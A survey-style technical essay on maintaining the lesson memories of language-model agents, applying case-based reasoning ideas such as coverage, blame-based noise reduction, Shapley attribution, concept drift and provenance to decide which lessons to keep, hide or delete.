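*Competence Guided Model for Casebase Maintenance* (Mathew and Chakraborti, 2017) extends the idea of competence to solutions that a system composes from several cases. An agent's lessons can depend on each other in a similar way. A note on how to run a project's tests fixes no bug, but without it the agent may be unable to check a repair that another lesson suggests. If the agent's policy credits only lessons that solve a task alone, the agent may delete the testing note.

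### How well a store represents future problems

Smyth and Keane state that their method depends on the stored cases being a good sample of future problems. If they aren't, the estimates of competence become unreliable.

Inspecting a store can't show what is missing from it, because a case base may cover every problem it contains and still fail on a new kind of problem. Watson, in *Case-Based Reasoning 6*, calls such a gap a competence hole and points out that some holes are harmless because they correspond to combinations that can't occur. Zhang, Zhang and Leake add that a system that starts with a few cases and works in a changing domain may never have a complete store to reduce.

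If an agent writes lessons only after failures, its memory overrepresents hard tasks and contains almost nothing about the tasks it handles well. An estimate based on that memory would exaggerate how often the agent needs help.

Deletion also distorts the sample. After the six-case store shrinks to *a*, *e* and *f*, each remaining case covers only its own problem, so the store no longer shows that *a* solves three problems and *f* only one. If the system recomputed coverage from the reduced store, all three cases would score the same. An agent could avoid this by keeping a list of past tasks even after it deletes the lessons about them. Task descriptions take up little storage, and the agent doesn't have to load them into its prompt.

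### Checking coverage in a language-model agent

The older experiments could check coverage by calculation. Yang and Zhu counted the steps missing from a solution, and Leake and Wilson's planner counted the steps needed to extend a route. There is no such rule for a language model. To find out whether a lesson about time zones helps with a failing calendar test, the agent has to attempt the repair with the lesson in its prompt, and it may succeed on one try and fail on the next.

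The harness already computes text similarity, which can identify pairs of lessons that may be redundant. Similarity can't confirm that they are, because similar failures can have different causes. It can also miss redundant pairs, because two lessons with little wording in common can prevent the same mistake.

*AdaRepair-Mem* (Luo, Guo and colleagues, September 2026) describes a repair agent that remembers earlier attempts at fixing bugs. The paper uses "coverage" to mean the number of memories available for a project, a still simpler substitute that doesn't measure how many problems those memories solve.

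The system divides a repair into five stages: reproducing the bug, locating it, writing a patch, refining the patch and validating it. Each stage has its own memories. The agent first looks for memories from the same project. If it finds fewer than ten, it adds up to 50 from other projects, and if that still isn't enough, it adds memories of the same type of repair. It then ranks the candidates by relevance, past success and level of detail, with a penalty for overlapping text, and puts the top three in the prompt.

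Luo and colleagues built this on ExpeRepair, an earlier agent with memory, and changed only the retrieval. Both agents used Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o4-mini. The new retrieval raised the share of bugs fixed from 48.3% to 51.0% on the 300 bugs of SWE-Bench Lite, and from 57.2% to 63.2% on the 500 bugs of SWE-Bench Verified. On SWE-Bench Verified, the average cost per bug also fell from $1.74 to $1.52. These results are good evidence that the new retrieval is better overall.

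The evidence that coverage explains the improvement is much weaker. Luo and colleagues used a sample of 150 bugs to compare projects with many, some and few memories.

| Memories per project | Fixed with the base system | Fixed with AdaRepair-Mem |
|---|---|---|
| Many (82 and 31) | 63.1% | 65.8% |
| Some (18 and 15) | 41.2% | 52.3% |
| Few (3 and 1) | 55.3% | 58.3% |

The projects with the fewest memories gained 3.0 points from borrowing, while the middle group gained 11.1, which suggests that a shortage of memories wasn't the main obstacle. They also did better than the middle group before borrowing, so the number of memories doesn't predict success very well. Some projects probably have easier bugs.

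Luo and colleagues also removed one part of the system at a time, testing each change on two sets of 24 bugs each. Without borrowing from other projects, the success rate fell from 70.8% to 50.0% on the first set but stayed at 75.0% on the second. Without the ranking by quality, it fell to 45.8% on the first and 58.3% on the second. Each bug accounts for about four percentage points, and the experimenters chose the Verified bugs partly by whether earlier runs had solved them. Choosing good memories may matter more than having enough of them, but these sets are too small to settle it.

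### What the model can do without lessons

Footprint deletion protects pivotal cases because a pure case-based system, unlike PRODIGY or FUNES, can't solve a problem without a suitable case. Leake and Wilson suggest that a system able to solve any problem from scratch could maintain its case base for efficiency alone.

A language-model agent falls between these two types. It solves many tasks unaided, solves some only with the right lesson, and fails others with or without one. In Luo and colleagues' comparison, two repair systems without memory, both using Claude 3.5 Sonnet, fixed 50.8% and 53.6% of the bugs in SWE-Bench Verified. The agents with memory also used a second model, so the comparison doesn't isolate what memory adds. The results without memory do show that the agent would have fixed more than half of these bugs with an empty store. Current models are stronger, so they presumably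 need lessons for fewer of these bugs.

The older definition would give a lesson credit for all of those tasks. A stricter definition seems to follow from this, although it is an inference and doesn't come from the literature on case-based reasoning: a lesson covers a task only if the agent fails the task without any lessons and succeeds with that lesson. Since agents don't succeed consistently, a practical version compares success rates. If *p*₀(*t*) is the success rate on task *t* with an empty store, and *p*(*t*, *m*) is the rate with only lesson *m* in the prompt,

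Coverage(*m*) = all tasks *t* for which *p*(*t*, *m*) − *p*₀(*t*) is larger than a chosen margin.

The comparison tests each of the two timeout notes separately, starting from an empty store. If the agent instead removed one lesson at a time, duplicates would hide each other's effect, because the remaining copy would still cover the same cases. Tested separately, both notes would help, and the overlap in their coverage would show that the agent needs only one.

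Under this definition, *d* and *e* cover nothing if the model can already fix database timeouts, so the agent can delete both. The leap-year note *f* is pivotal only if the model misses leap-year bugs without it. A new model may solve tasks that once needed a lesson, so an agent should remeasure coverage after an upgrade.

A lesson does not automatically cover the task it came from. When Zhao, Zhang and colleagues had agents learn from repeated failures on WebArena tasks, the agents still failed most of those tasks afterwards.

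The greedy policy's 63% guarantee doesn't fully carry over either, though the policy may still be a sensible heuristic. Yang and Zhu's proof requires that a new case never makes the system fail on a problem it could already solve. But a new lesson can displace a better one in the prompt, and ReasoningBank's shopping agent did worse with four retrieved experiences than with one. The proof also requires that a case adds no more to a large store than to a small one, and two lessons that work only in combination violate this condition.

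### The cost of measuring coverage

Measuring coverage this way is expensive. With *n* lessons, *m* tasks and *r* tries for each combination, the agent needs

*r* × *m* × (*n* + 1) attempts,

where the extra 1 is for the empty store. For 100 lessons, 100 tasks and five tries, that is 50,500 attempts. At $1.52 each, the average cost of AdaRepair-Mem on SWE-Bench Verified, it comes to about $77,000.

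An agent can avoid most of this. It can first try every task without lessons, which takes 500 attempts. If it reliably solves 60 of the 100 tasks, it needs to test lessons only on the other 40. For each of those, it can test only the lessons it would retrieve, since a lesson it never reads can't help. With three lessons per task and five tries per lesson, this adds 600 attempts, for a total of 1,100, or about $1,700.

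Five tries are enough to notice a lesson that turns constant failure into almost constant success, but not to reliably detect a smaller effect. To distinguish a success rate of 60% from one of 40%, the agent would need nearly 100 tries with the lesson and as many without it. Averaging over groups of similar tasks would help, but the agent wouldn't know which individual tasks a lesson covers.

A test that skips the tasks the agent already solves can't detect a lesson that makes the agent fail one of them. Coverage has the same limitation, because it counts the problems a case solves but doesn't subtract the ones it causes the system to get wrong. Marquer (2023) notes that deleting a case can raise a system's performance as well as lower it. If the leap-year note leads the agent to break working date code in other projects, the agent might do better without it, even though no other lesson covers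 leap years.

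## Noise and rare exceptions

The leap-year note can do this damage even if it is accurate, because the agent may retrieve it for an ordinary time-zone failure.

Noise consists of lessons that accidentally cause errors, either because they are wrong or mislead the agent when retrieved. Lessons planted on purpose are a separate problem. An exception is a correct lesson about an unusual problem, and it conflicts with the lessons nearest to it. Wrong lessons also tend to conflict with their neighbours, so it is hard to delete them without losing exceptions too.

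Most research on telling noise from rare exceptions concerns classification. Each stored case has a label, such as "spam", and the program labels a new item by a vote among the *k* most similar cases, its nearest neighbors. For example, ten stored date failures might have similar descriptions, with nine labeled "wrong time zone" and one labeled "leap-year bug". The odd label may be a mistake or the record of a real leap-year bug. The stored cases would look the same either way, so telling which it is takes outside evidence, such as a rerun of the original test.

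### Four ways to edit a store

Edited nearest neighbour, which Dennis Wilson published in 1972 (he is not Leake's co-author), removes the cases that disagree.

1. Find each case's nearest neighbours among the other cases, usually three.
2. Mark the case if most of them have a different label.
3. Delete all the marked cases.

The repeated form runs these steps on the remaining cases until a pass deletes nothing. With three neighbours, a leap-year case survives only if at least two of them are like it. The procedure deletes most isolated exceptions along with most isolated errors.

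Hart's condensed nearest neighbour, from 1968, removes redundant cases.

1. Start a new store with one case of each label.
2. Classify every other case by its nearest neighbour in the new store, and add the case if the result is wrong.
3. Repeat until a full pass adds nothing.

According to the survey *Prototype Selection for Nearest Neighbor Classification*, the store left after condensing classifies every original case correctly but isn't always the smallest that does. This guarantee includes mislabeled cases, and the store can usually reproduce a wrong label only by keeping the case itself. Condensing therefore discards ordinary cases and keeps the errors. Footprint deletion has a similar weakness, because a wrong lesson can look pivotal if no other lesson gives the same answer.

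IB3 waits for evidence about each case. Aha and Kibler, in *Noise-Tolerant Instance-Based Learning Algorithms*, introduced the idea that a stored case must prove itself a significantly good classifier before the program may use it. IB3 adds a new case when the store misclassifies it, then keeps a count of how often each stored case would have given nearby new cases the right label. It compares that accuracy with how common the label is:

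accept the case if the lower limit of its accuracy > the upper limit of its label's frequency,

drop the case if the upper limit of its accuracy < the lower limit of its label's frequency.

The limits come from confidence intervals. If 50 of the first 100 emails are spam, a 90% interval for the frequency of spam runs from 42% to 58%. A spam case that has been right three times out of three has a lower limit of 53%, which is below 58%, so IB3 doesn't accept it yet. At four out of four, the lower limit is 60% and IB3 accepts it. Aha, Kibler and Albert (1991) found in *Instance-Based Learning Algorithms* that an earlier version without this test saved storage but got worse rapidly as noise in the case descriptions increased. With the test, performance declined gradually. However, a rare exception has few chances to be right, and IB3 may drop it for getting the ordinary problems around it wrong.

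Iterative case filtering combines the two aims. It first runs edited nearest neighbour, then compares each case's coverage (the cases it can solve) with its reachability (the cases that can solve it). One case can solve another if they share a label and no case with a different label is closer to the second one. The algorithm deletes every case whose reachability set is larger than its coverage set, recomputes the sets, and repeats until nothing changes. This thins out the interior of each group and keeps the border.

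| Method | What tends to happen to a wrong case | What tends to happen to a rare exception |
|---|---|---|
| Edited nearest neighbour | Deleted | Deleted |
| Condensed nearest neighbour | Kept | Kept |
| IB3 | Dropped after enough errors | Left unused or dropped |
| Iterative case filtering | Deleted in the first stage | Deleted in the first stage |

Brighton and Mellish, who developed iterative case filtering, argue in *Advances in instance selection for instance-based learning algorithms* against assuming that one deletion criterion suits every domain. Removing all of a project's odd cases may do some good if half of them are errors, but it does harm if nearly all of them are real.

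### Which cases cause the errors

Edited nearest neighbour deletes the cases that their neighbours misclassify. A misclassified email may be good, however, with the fault in one of its neighbours, so Delany and Cunningham (2004), in *An Analysis of Case-Base Editing in a Spam Filtering System*, proposed deleting the cases that cause others to be misclassified.

Their method relies on a case's liability, the set of problems that it helps the system to get wrong. For a store *C*,

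Liability(*c*) = all *c*′ in *C* that the other cases misclassify, with *c* among the neighbours that voted for the wrong label.

Blame-based noise reduction uses this set together with coverage, which here means the cases that *c* helps to classify correctly.

1. Classify every case from its neighbours, and work out all the coverage and liability sets.
2. Sort the cases by the size of their liability sets, largest first.
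3. Take out the first case and reclassify everything in its coverage set. If all of it still comes out right, the deletion stands. If not, put the case back.
4. Continue down the list until the remaining cases have no liabilities.

Real spam that looks legitimate is the hard example. The table shows an invented store of five emails, including an advertisement written like a note from a colleague. For simplicity, a new email takes the label of the nearest stored email.

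| Email | Label | Nearest email | Result | Nearest email without the disguised ad | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lunch note | Legitimate | Disguised ad | Wrong | Meeting note | Right |
| Meeting note | Legitimate | Disguised ad | Wrong | Lunch note | Right |
| Disguised ad | Spam | Loan offer | Right | | |
| Loan offer | Spam | Disguised ad | Right | Pill offer | Right |
| Pill offer | Spam | Loan offer | Right | Loan offer | Right |

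The disguised ad has two liabilities, the lunch note and the meeting note, and covers one email, the loan offer. The algorithm removes the ad and checks the loan offer. The pill offer now classifies it correctly, so the ad stays deleted, and both notes are also classified correctly. Edited nearest neighbour with one neighbour would instead delete the two notes, leaving only spam in the store.

The ad is correctly labelled as spam, but the filter works better without it. If the store also had no pill offer, the loan offer's nearest neighbour would be the meeting note, and the filter would classify the loan offer as legitimate. Because the algorithm puts coverage before reducing errors, it would then restore the ad, even though the ad causes two errors and prevents only one.

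Delany and Cunningham follow this with conservative redundancy reduction, which sorts the cases by coverage, smallest first. It keeps the first case, removes the cases it covers, and repeats with the next remaining case. Relative coverage uses the opposite order, so the cases with large coverage come first and each removes many others at once. Starting with small coverage keeps more cases, especially near the border between spam and legitimate email.

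They tested both methods on four sets of 1,000 emails, each half spam. Conservative redundancy reduction deleted far fewer cases than the leading alternatives and classified new emails significantly better. Spam filtering may favor cautious editing because spam varies so much, so Pasquier, Delany and Cunningham (2005) tested the blame-based method on a wide variety of other datasets in *Blame-Based Noise Reduction*. It generally beat repeated edited nearest neighbour, but both were far from perfect at removing artificially added noise.

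### A correct lesson that causes failures

The narrower time-zone lesson can do the same kind of harm as the disguised ad. Under this lesson, the agent checks the machine's time zone if a date test fails and the result is off by whole hours. But a program might ignore daylight saving time, which would make its results an hour off in summer. If the agent then retrieves the lesson and switches the machine from New York time to UTC, which has no daylight saving, the test will pass with the bug still in the program.

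An early version of *Hippo* (2026), a memory system for agents, stored a sound lesson but misapplied it on GitLab, a code-hosting site. One task asked which repositories with more than 100 stars the user had contributed to, and the expected answer was "N/A". The lesson was to return N/A if no repository exceeded the threshold. On three related tasks, the agent retrieved this lesson and answered N/A even though each had repositories to report, and it failed all eight attempts at each task. A later version instead stored a procedure for sorting the user's projects by stars and checking the counts, and all 24 attempts succeeded. The model that wrote the first lesson could see the expected answer, and the later version changed more than the lesson, so the comparison doesn't show exactly how much harm the N/A lesson did.

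The same lesson can also appear in both successes and failures on one task. *Review the Episodes, Refine the Lessons* (2026) describes robots that store coordinates from earlier attempts. Of 20 episodes of tightening a nut, 14 succeeded and 6 failed. In all 20, more than half of the movements went to points near stored coordinates. The robot might have failed more often without the coordinates, so the failure count alone doesn't show that they were harmful.

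Section by section comparison of neighbours, as in edited nearest neighbour, doesn't transfer well to written lessons. Two labels either match or they don't, but "check the time zone" and "check the leap-year rule" can both be good advice for the same failing test. Blame transfers better, because it depends on outcomes. With *p*₀(*t*) as the success rate on task *t* without lessons and *p*(*t*, *m*) as the rate with only lesson *m*, the counterpart of the earlier definition of coverage is

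Liability(*m*) = all tasks *t* for which *p*₀(*t*) − *p*(*t*, *m*) is larger than a chosen margin.

As with coverage, the agent can measure this only by attempting tasks again, and it usually reads several lessons at once.

### Blame from the retrieval log

The cheapest approach is to use the record of past tasks, which lists the lessons the agent retrieved each time and whether it succeeded. Behnam (2026), in *Top-k Retrieval Leaves Memory Value Undetermined*, proves that this record can't show what any single lesson is worth if the agent always retrieves the same number. In the simplest version, each lesson adds a fixed amount to the chance of success:

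expected outcome = baseline + sum of the values of the retrieved lessons.

If an agent always reads three lessons and succeeds 70% of the time, its success rate without them might be 40%, with each lesson adding 10 points, or 85%, with each taking away 5. Both explanations fit the record, and more tasks of the same kind won't show which is right. The record may still show that one lesson is better than another, but it can't show whether either is better than no lesson, which a deletion rule depends on. The proof also holds when lessons interact.

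Behnam checked 14 memory benchmarks in 55 configurations, and none determined the value of any single memory. Most of them fix the number of memories retrieved. They also give each question or document its own memories, so there is little overlap to help separate one memory's value from another's.

Varying the number of lessons retrieved helps, but it isn't enough if the agent always takes them from the top of the same ranking. Behnam's method, LEDGER, also gives about 40% of the places to relevant memories that the agent has retrieved least often. On HotpotQA, a set of questions that require combining facts from several texts, the share of memories with a determined value rose from 0.1% to 79.7%. Accuracy there fell by 2.6 points, and the loss came from questions where ordinary search had already found all the evidence. On LoCoMo, a set of questions about long conversations, accuracy rose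 by 2.7 points.

That share came from asking 300 questions 24 times each, and a working agent rarely gets that much repetition. The values are also averages over all questions, so a lesson that helps on some tasks and hurts on as many others would have a value near zero, just like a lesson that does nothing.

### Removing a lesson and running the task again

Experiments can separate those two lessons. The system in *Memory as Belief* reruns each completed task once for every retrieved memory, leaving that memory out. With *R* equal to 1 for success and 0 for failure,

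credit(*m*) = *R*(all retrieved memories) − *R*(all except *m*).

A credit of −1 means the agent failed with the memory and succeeded without it. The system uses the results to train a small estimator that predicts how useful a memory will be on a particular task. The same memory can therefore rank high for one task and low for another, which suits exceptions because they apply to only some tasks.

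Across five benchmarks of exam questions and coding problems, the average score with DeepSeek-V4-Flash rose from 48.2% without memory to 53.4%, and with Gemini-2.5-Flash from 48.6% to 54.6%. The best competing memory systems reached 49.5% and 52.1%, respectively. The system also samples several attempts when it forms memories, so credit may not explain the whole gain. In a more specific test, replacing the credit formula with one that compared each memory alone against no memory lowered scores on all three benchmarks used. A memory's effect depends on the others in the prompt, and *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) makes the general point that removing a component shows its effect only within the configuration that contained it.

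Leaving out one memory at a time misses harmful duplicates as well as useful ones, because the agent still fails if another copy of the error remains. *MeClear* (Yang, Sun and colleagues, 2026) instead uses the Shapley value, a method from game theory for dividing a joint result among the participants. It adds the retrieved memories to an empty prompt in random order, records how much each one changes the outcome, and averages the changes over 16 orders. Suppose two memories contain the same error, and either one alone lowers success by 60 points. Whichever is added first scores −60 and the other scores zero. Each comes first half the time, so each averages −30, whereas leaving one out gives both a score of zero.

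The test used 745 cases built from 368 LoCoMo questions. Each case had one or two errors planted among the memories. The system hides the worst-scoring memories one at a time and checks whether the agent now answers correctly. The table shows how often this recovered the right answer.

| Planted error | Test cases | Leave one out | MeClear |
|---|---|---|---|
| One wrong memory | 375 | 87.2% | 89.6% |
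| Two memories, either of which causes the failure | 285 | 6.3% | 68.4% |
| Two memories that cause it only together | 85 | about 90% | 91.8% |
| All | 745 | 56.8% | 82.3% |

(The figure of about 90% follows from the other results in the column.) The advantage comes almost entirely from duplicates. That may matter a lot for agents that add every lesson, since they can draw the same wrong lesson from several failures. ProxySPEX, an existing method that estimates influence from random subsets, recovered about 77% overall, so the gain over a strong alternative is much smaller than the gain over leaving one out. The errors were artificial, and Yang and colleagues included only those they had confirmed to cause a failure.

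Harm can build up across more than two memories. In one example from *Beyond the Shadows of Plato's Cave* (2026), an agent answered a question correctly with one to eight retrieved memories. With 12 or more, it repeated a doubling operation from the memories and got the answer wrong. With 16 such memories in the prompt, removing any one would probably not change the answer.

MeClear hides a memory only for the current question and leaves the store unchanged, because the memory may be needed later. This avoids the choice that blame-based noise reduction has to make about the disguised ad when there is no pill offer. But the system can't determine whether hiding a memory helped without first establishing whether the answer is correct.

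The method in *Causal Intervention-Based Memory Selection for Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Srivastava, 2026) has the same requirement. It answers each question without memory, with one candidate memory, and with an altered copy of that memory, then keeps the memory if it improves the answer. It had the best success rate of the methods compared, 81.6% on 87 questions, and rejected 99% of harmful memories. These results are weak evidence of how it would do in ordinary use, because it scored its trial answers against the correct one before choosing what to read, and also used the benchmark's own labels of which memories were harmful. The method is better suited to reviewing old tasks with known outcomes.

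### The cost of reruns

With three retrieved lessons, leaving out one at a time takes three extra attempts per task, which raises the cost to about $6 at AdaRepair-Mem's average of $1.52 per bug. Trying every possible set of three lessons takes eight attempts, or about $12. Five lessons have 32 possible sets, which is feasible for short questions like those in LoCoMo but expensive for repairs. *Signal or Noise?* (2026) reports an experiment that removed parts of written guides for web development. Testing three parts took 180 runs, over five projects and four models with three repeats.

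Two papers describe cheaper ways to make these comparisons. *Dual-Grained Agent Memory and Shapley Context Attribution for Multimodal Agentic Learner* (2026) describes a system that attempts each training problem once with each of a limited number of random subsets of its stored rules, then estimates every rule's contribution from the results. *MemLens* (2026) describes a system that saves money by running the comparisons on a small, weaker model. However, a weak model may benefit from lessons that the main model doesn't need, and may misapply different lessons than the main model would.

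### When outcomes change by themselves

All these comparisons assume that a changed outcome is due to the missing lesson. Renor (2026), in *One Run Is Not Enough*, measured how often outcomes change under the same conditions. A coding agent running on the small model Gemma 4 31B attempted 48 tasks twice without memory, and nine of them (19%) had a different outcome the second time.

At that rate, a lesson with no effect would appear to have one. If the agent attempts 40 tasks once with the lesson and once without, about seven or eight outcomes will differ by chance. The lesson will therefore appear to cause about four failures, which count as liabilities, and about four successes, which count as tasks it covers. A policy that deletes lessons for a single apparent liability would soon empty the store.

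Renor's main experiment shows how noise can mislead. Whenever the harness shortened the conversation to save space, it reminded the agent of its latest finding. On the first 48 tasks, the agent solved 29 with the reminder and 25 without. On 50 more tasks, it solved 18 with the reminder and 23 without, bringing the totals to 47 and 48. An experiment with 98 tasks can reliably detect only effects of about 12 points or more, and few single lessons are likely to have an average effect that large. The reminder isn't a lesson from an earlier task, and a stronger model may be more consistent, but the same limit applies to any agent whose results vary this much.

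More attempts reduce the problem, but Ye and colleagues point out that new tasks give more information than retries of the same failure, which tend to have similar outcomes. This makes rare exceptions especially hard to judge. An agent can rerun the one task that produced the leap-year note, but it may have no other leap-year bugs to try, while it has plenty of ordinary date failures on which the note can mislead it. Evidence of harm will therefore build up much faster than evidence of benefit, even if the note is worth keeping, so hiding it on ordinary date tasks is safer than deleting it.

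## Outdated lessons and the lessons derived from them

Rerunning a task shows whether a lesson hurts the agent on the current version of the code. Suppose a project's tests expect UTC, and the agent stores that fact in January. In June, the developers switch the tests to New York time. The lesson is now wrong, although it was correct when the agent stored it.

### Never true, or no longer true

A lesson that was never true looks the same in the store as one that has stopped being true, but the two need different corrections. For example, an agent may have stored the lesson that the tests expect UTC. If they never did, every repair the agent based on that lesson is suspect, along with any lesson it drew from those repairs. If the lesson stopped being true in June, the earlier repairs are probably sound, and the lesson still holds for a developer maintaining the version released in March. In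 that case, the agent should record when the lesson stopped applying and keep it for work on the older version.

Concept drift is a change over time in the right answer to the same kind of problem. Spam is a standard example, because spammers keep changing their messages to get past filters. In 2005, Delany, Cunningham and colleagues updated a case-based spam filter by adding new emails as cases and periodically reselecting the features, such as particular words, that it compared. Both kinds of update helped the filter keep up. An agent may also need to change which features it compares when it looks for lessons. If a project renames its billing module, a search may miss a correct lesson filed under the old name.

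Past results are a slow way to detect that a lesson is outdated. Under Xiong and colleagues' deletion by results, with a threshold of 0.5, a lesson that has succeeded 20 times has to fail 20 times in a row before the agent deletes it. MemRL's scores react faster. With α = 0.1, a score of 1 drops below 0.5 after seven failures. Even so, the agent has to fail seven repairs to detect a change that it could have found immediately in the project's settings file.

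### When an agent should drop what looks outdated

*When Should LLM Agents Forget?* (Vinayaka, 2026) tested whether leaving out outdated memories improves an agent's answers. The test used 530 questions about invented facts, such as where a user lives after saying "I live in Boston" and later "I moved to Austin". Each question came with about ten memories. A step called the resolver labeled each memory as current or outdated, and the harness then built the prompt in one of three ways.

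- Keep every memory, without labels.
- Keep every memory, with labels.
- Drop the memories labeled as outdated, unless the question is about the past.

When all the labels were correct, dropping outdated memories raised accuracy from 60.0% to 77.5% for GPT-4o-mini, from 55.8% to 76.0% for Claude Haiku 4.5, and from 58.3% to 81.7% for Claude Sonnet 5. Vinayaka then replaced a growing share of the labels with wrong ones. The table shows the results for GPT-4o-mini on 204 of the questions. The last two columns give the change in accuracy, in percentage points, compared with keeping all memories without labels.

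| Correct labels | Needed facts dropped by mistake | Keep everything, with labels | Drop what looks outdated |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0% | +15.7 | +18.1 |
| 89% | 5.4% | +9.3 | +10.8 |
| 83% | 9.3% | +5.4 | +7.4 |
| 74% | 16.7% | −2.0 | +1.5 |
| 61% | 25.5% | −11.8 | −9.8 |
| 55% | 27.9% | −11.8 | −12.3 |

Keeping every lesson with a label was no safer than dropping lessons, because a wrong label could steer the model away from the right fact even though that fact was still in the prompt.

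The direction of the errors also mattered. In a test with Claude Haiku 4.5, Vinayaka introduced one kind of error at a time. At an error rate of 20%, dropping still gained 18.0 points when the errors kept outdated facts, but only 4.7 when they removed current ones. At 40%, it gained 10.7 points in the first case and lost 3.3 in the second.

Label accuracy alone is a poor guide to whether a resolver will help the model. A simple resolver that sorted statements by date got 81% of the labels right on the full set of questions, but dropping memories based on its labels did not improve GPT-4o-mini's performance. One of its faults was treating a repeated statement as a duplicate. If a project moved from UTC to local time and back, this resolver would merge the second UTC statement into the first and label local time as current.

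Vinayaka recommends dropping memories only after measuring, on similar data, how often the agent loses a fact it needs. Otherwise, the agent should keep everything without labels. In a trial of this advice, the harness tested both policies on half of the 204 questions and used the better one on the other half. Accuracy averaged 65.5% over the six error levels, compared with 64.1% for always dropping and 56.9% for always keeping. Most of the gain over always keeping came from dropping memories, and choosing when to drop them added only 1.4 percentage points.

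These were facts about invented people, and repair lessons may behave differently. On new questions from a published benchmark, dropping memories raised the score by 3 points (95% interval −1 to +8). The experiment also only left memories out of the prompt, whereas an agent that deletes a current lesson from its store loses it for every later task.

### When feedback comes late

An agent needs some sign that a lesson is outdated or wrong before it can label it that way. Leake and Whitehead argued in *Case Provenance* (2007) that case-based systems had relied too much on getting feedback promptly.

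Feedback can be missing, late or partial. One help desk heard back from fewer than 8% of the people it advised. A new product may be in use for months or years before its faults appear, and its designers keep designing in the meantime. Feedback is partial when it covers the result but not every step. If CHEF, the recipe planner, learns to cook two ingredients separately because they spoil each other, and later replaces both with ingredients that don't, it will still cook them separately. Because the dish turns out fine, the wasted step never shows up in the feedback.

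Leake and Whitehead give an example of how a system's unconfirmed decisions can affect its later ones. A program decides on loans of $20,000 by copying the decision for the applicant with the most similar income. It starts with two confirmed cases, a refusal at an income of $40,000 and an approval at $125,000. Three people then apply in turn, with incomes of $60,000, $80,000 and $100,000, and the program stores each of its decisions as a new case.

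In that order, the program refuses all three. The first applicant is closest to the refusal at $40,000. The second is $20,000 from the first, which the program has just refused, and $45,000 from the approval. The third is $20,000 from the second and $25,000 from the approval. If the applications arrive in reverse order, the approvals spread downward instead.

| | $60,000 | $80,000 | $100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
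| Lowest income first | Refused | Refused | Refused |
| Highest income first | Tie | Approved | Approved |
| Using only the two confirmed cases | Refused | Refused | Approved |

The last row shows that the order matters only because the program treats its own unconfirmed decisions as confirmed. Language-model agents that add every attempt to memory take the same risk, and errors spread this way in Xiong and colleagues' experiments.

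### Tracing a correction through the store

Leake and Whitehead's remedy is to record each case's provenance, meaning where it came from and which earlier cases the program built it on. If the program adapts case *P* to produce case *C*, *P* is the parent and *C* is the child. The descendants of *P* are its children, their children, and so on.

They tested this by predicting house prices in Boston and the age of abalone, a kind of shellfish. The program began with 100 correct cases. For each new problem, it took the most similar case, adjusted the answer for the difference in size, and stored the result. It then deleted a random case to keep the store at 100.

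- Delay. An expert corrected each new case 1 to 50 problems after the program had stored it. The average error rose until the first correction arrived and then slowly fell.
- Chain length. Without any corrections, the error grew with the average number of adaptations between the stored cases and a known answer.
- Spreading a correction. After each problem, the expert corrected one case at random, and the program recalculated the cases related to it. Every way of doing this reduced the error, and the best ones reduced it by 12% to 17%. Corrections to children and descendants helped more than corrections to parents and ancestors, because a case has only one parent here but can have many children.
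- Choosing what to correct. The expert corrected the case with the longest chain of adaptations behind it. The error was 75% lower on abalone and 82% lower on house prices than with random choices.

The last two gains are both relative to correcting cases at random, so choosing the right case to check helped far more than spreading the correction afterwards. Leake and Whitehead note that their adaptation rule was crude, and that a more accurate one would add less error at each step and leave less to fix using provenance. An agent's harness could still count how many successive lessons the agent has derived from one another since a test or a person last confirmed one. That count would be easy to keep and would give a human reviewer a place to start.

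Looking for relatives by similarity instead of descent worked about as well as correcting children on the abalone data, but only about as well as correcting parents on house prices. It also took more computing time because the program had to search the whole store.

Provenance can reveal a problem even with an accurate case. Leake and Whitehead imagine a house that sold for an unusually high price because the buyers wanted to live near their babysitter. The recorded price is correct, but estimates based on it keep coming out too high. A system that tracks those estimates could attach a warning to the case, such as "tends to suggest values 10% too high".

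Leake and Dial extended the idea in 2008, in *Using Case Provenance to Propagate Feedback to Cases and Adaptations*. A bad answer can come from a good case that was badly adapted, so they also used provenance to assign blame to adaptation rules and to help choose which rules the system applied next. In an agent, the language model does the adapting, which makes blame harder to assign. The harness can at least record which model and which instructions produced each lesson. If a faulty prompt led the model to write overly broad rules for a week, the operator could then find all of that week's lessons.

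Derived lessons are also harder to correct than derived prices. When a house price changes, a program can recalculate every price derived from it with the same formula. An agent that corrects a lesson about time zones has no formula for updating the lesson about calendar tests it derived from it, so it can only mark the second lesson as doubtful and check it again.

### Marking the memories that depend on an outdated one

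Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026; a different Wang), in *PACMI*, do this for language-model agents. Their system stores memories in a graph whose links record which memories support others and which decisions used them. When new evidence arrives, a model decides which memories it replaces, and ordinary code follows the links from those memories.

In a version of their hotel example, an agent remembers that Hotel X has rooms on January 10, concludes that the hotel suits the trip, and decides to book it. The agent then learns that the hotel is sold out. The system gives each memory one of four states, which raises or lowers that memory's rank when the agent asks about the present.

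| State | In the example | Effect on the ranking score |
|---|---|---|
| Active | Facts about another hotel | +0.12 |
| Needs verification | The conclusion that Hotel X suits the trip | +0.04 |
| Historical only | The decision to book Hotel X | −0.10 |
| Superseded | The memory that Hotel X has rooms | −0.22 |

A similarity search might confuse the two hotels, but the other hotel's memory stays active because no link connects it to the outdated one. The system never deletes the text. For questions about the past, it ranks historical and superseded memories higher.

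The test had 100 invented cases, each with six memories and three questions. One question was about the present, one was about the past, and one assumed that the outdated fact was still true. PACMI answered 99% of the questions correctly, compared with 90% for the best alternative, which links related notes but doesn't track whether they are valid. The whole gap came from the questions with an outdated assumption, where the scores were 97% and 71%. Another alternative, which rewrote outdated memories in place, correctly answered only 42% of the questions about the past. All the other systems got at least 95% of those right, which is good evidence for keeping the old text.

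The evidence for following the links is weaker. When the experimenters turned that part off, errors rose from 3 to 11 out of 300, which was not quite statistically significant (*p* = 0.057). Removing the step that looks for outdated assumptions in a question did much more damage, cutting accuracy to 83%. One reason following the links made less difference is that each case had only seven items, including the new evidence, and the prompt held five of them, so the model usually saw the new evidence alongside the affected memories and could work out the consequences itself. It might not with thousands of memories, but that wasn't tested here. The benchmark also supplied the links, which a working agent would have to record or infer.

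### What remains after deletion

Following links finds only the memories the agent derived from the outdated one. Other records may lead to the same conclusion independently. In *MEMCUT*, Zhang, Cao and colleagues (2026) measured how much information remains in such records. They wrote 456 secrets into long conversations between a user and an assistant, then had the user ask the assistant to forget them.

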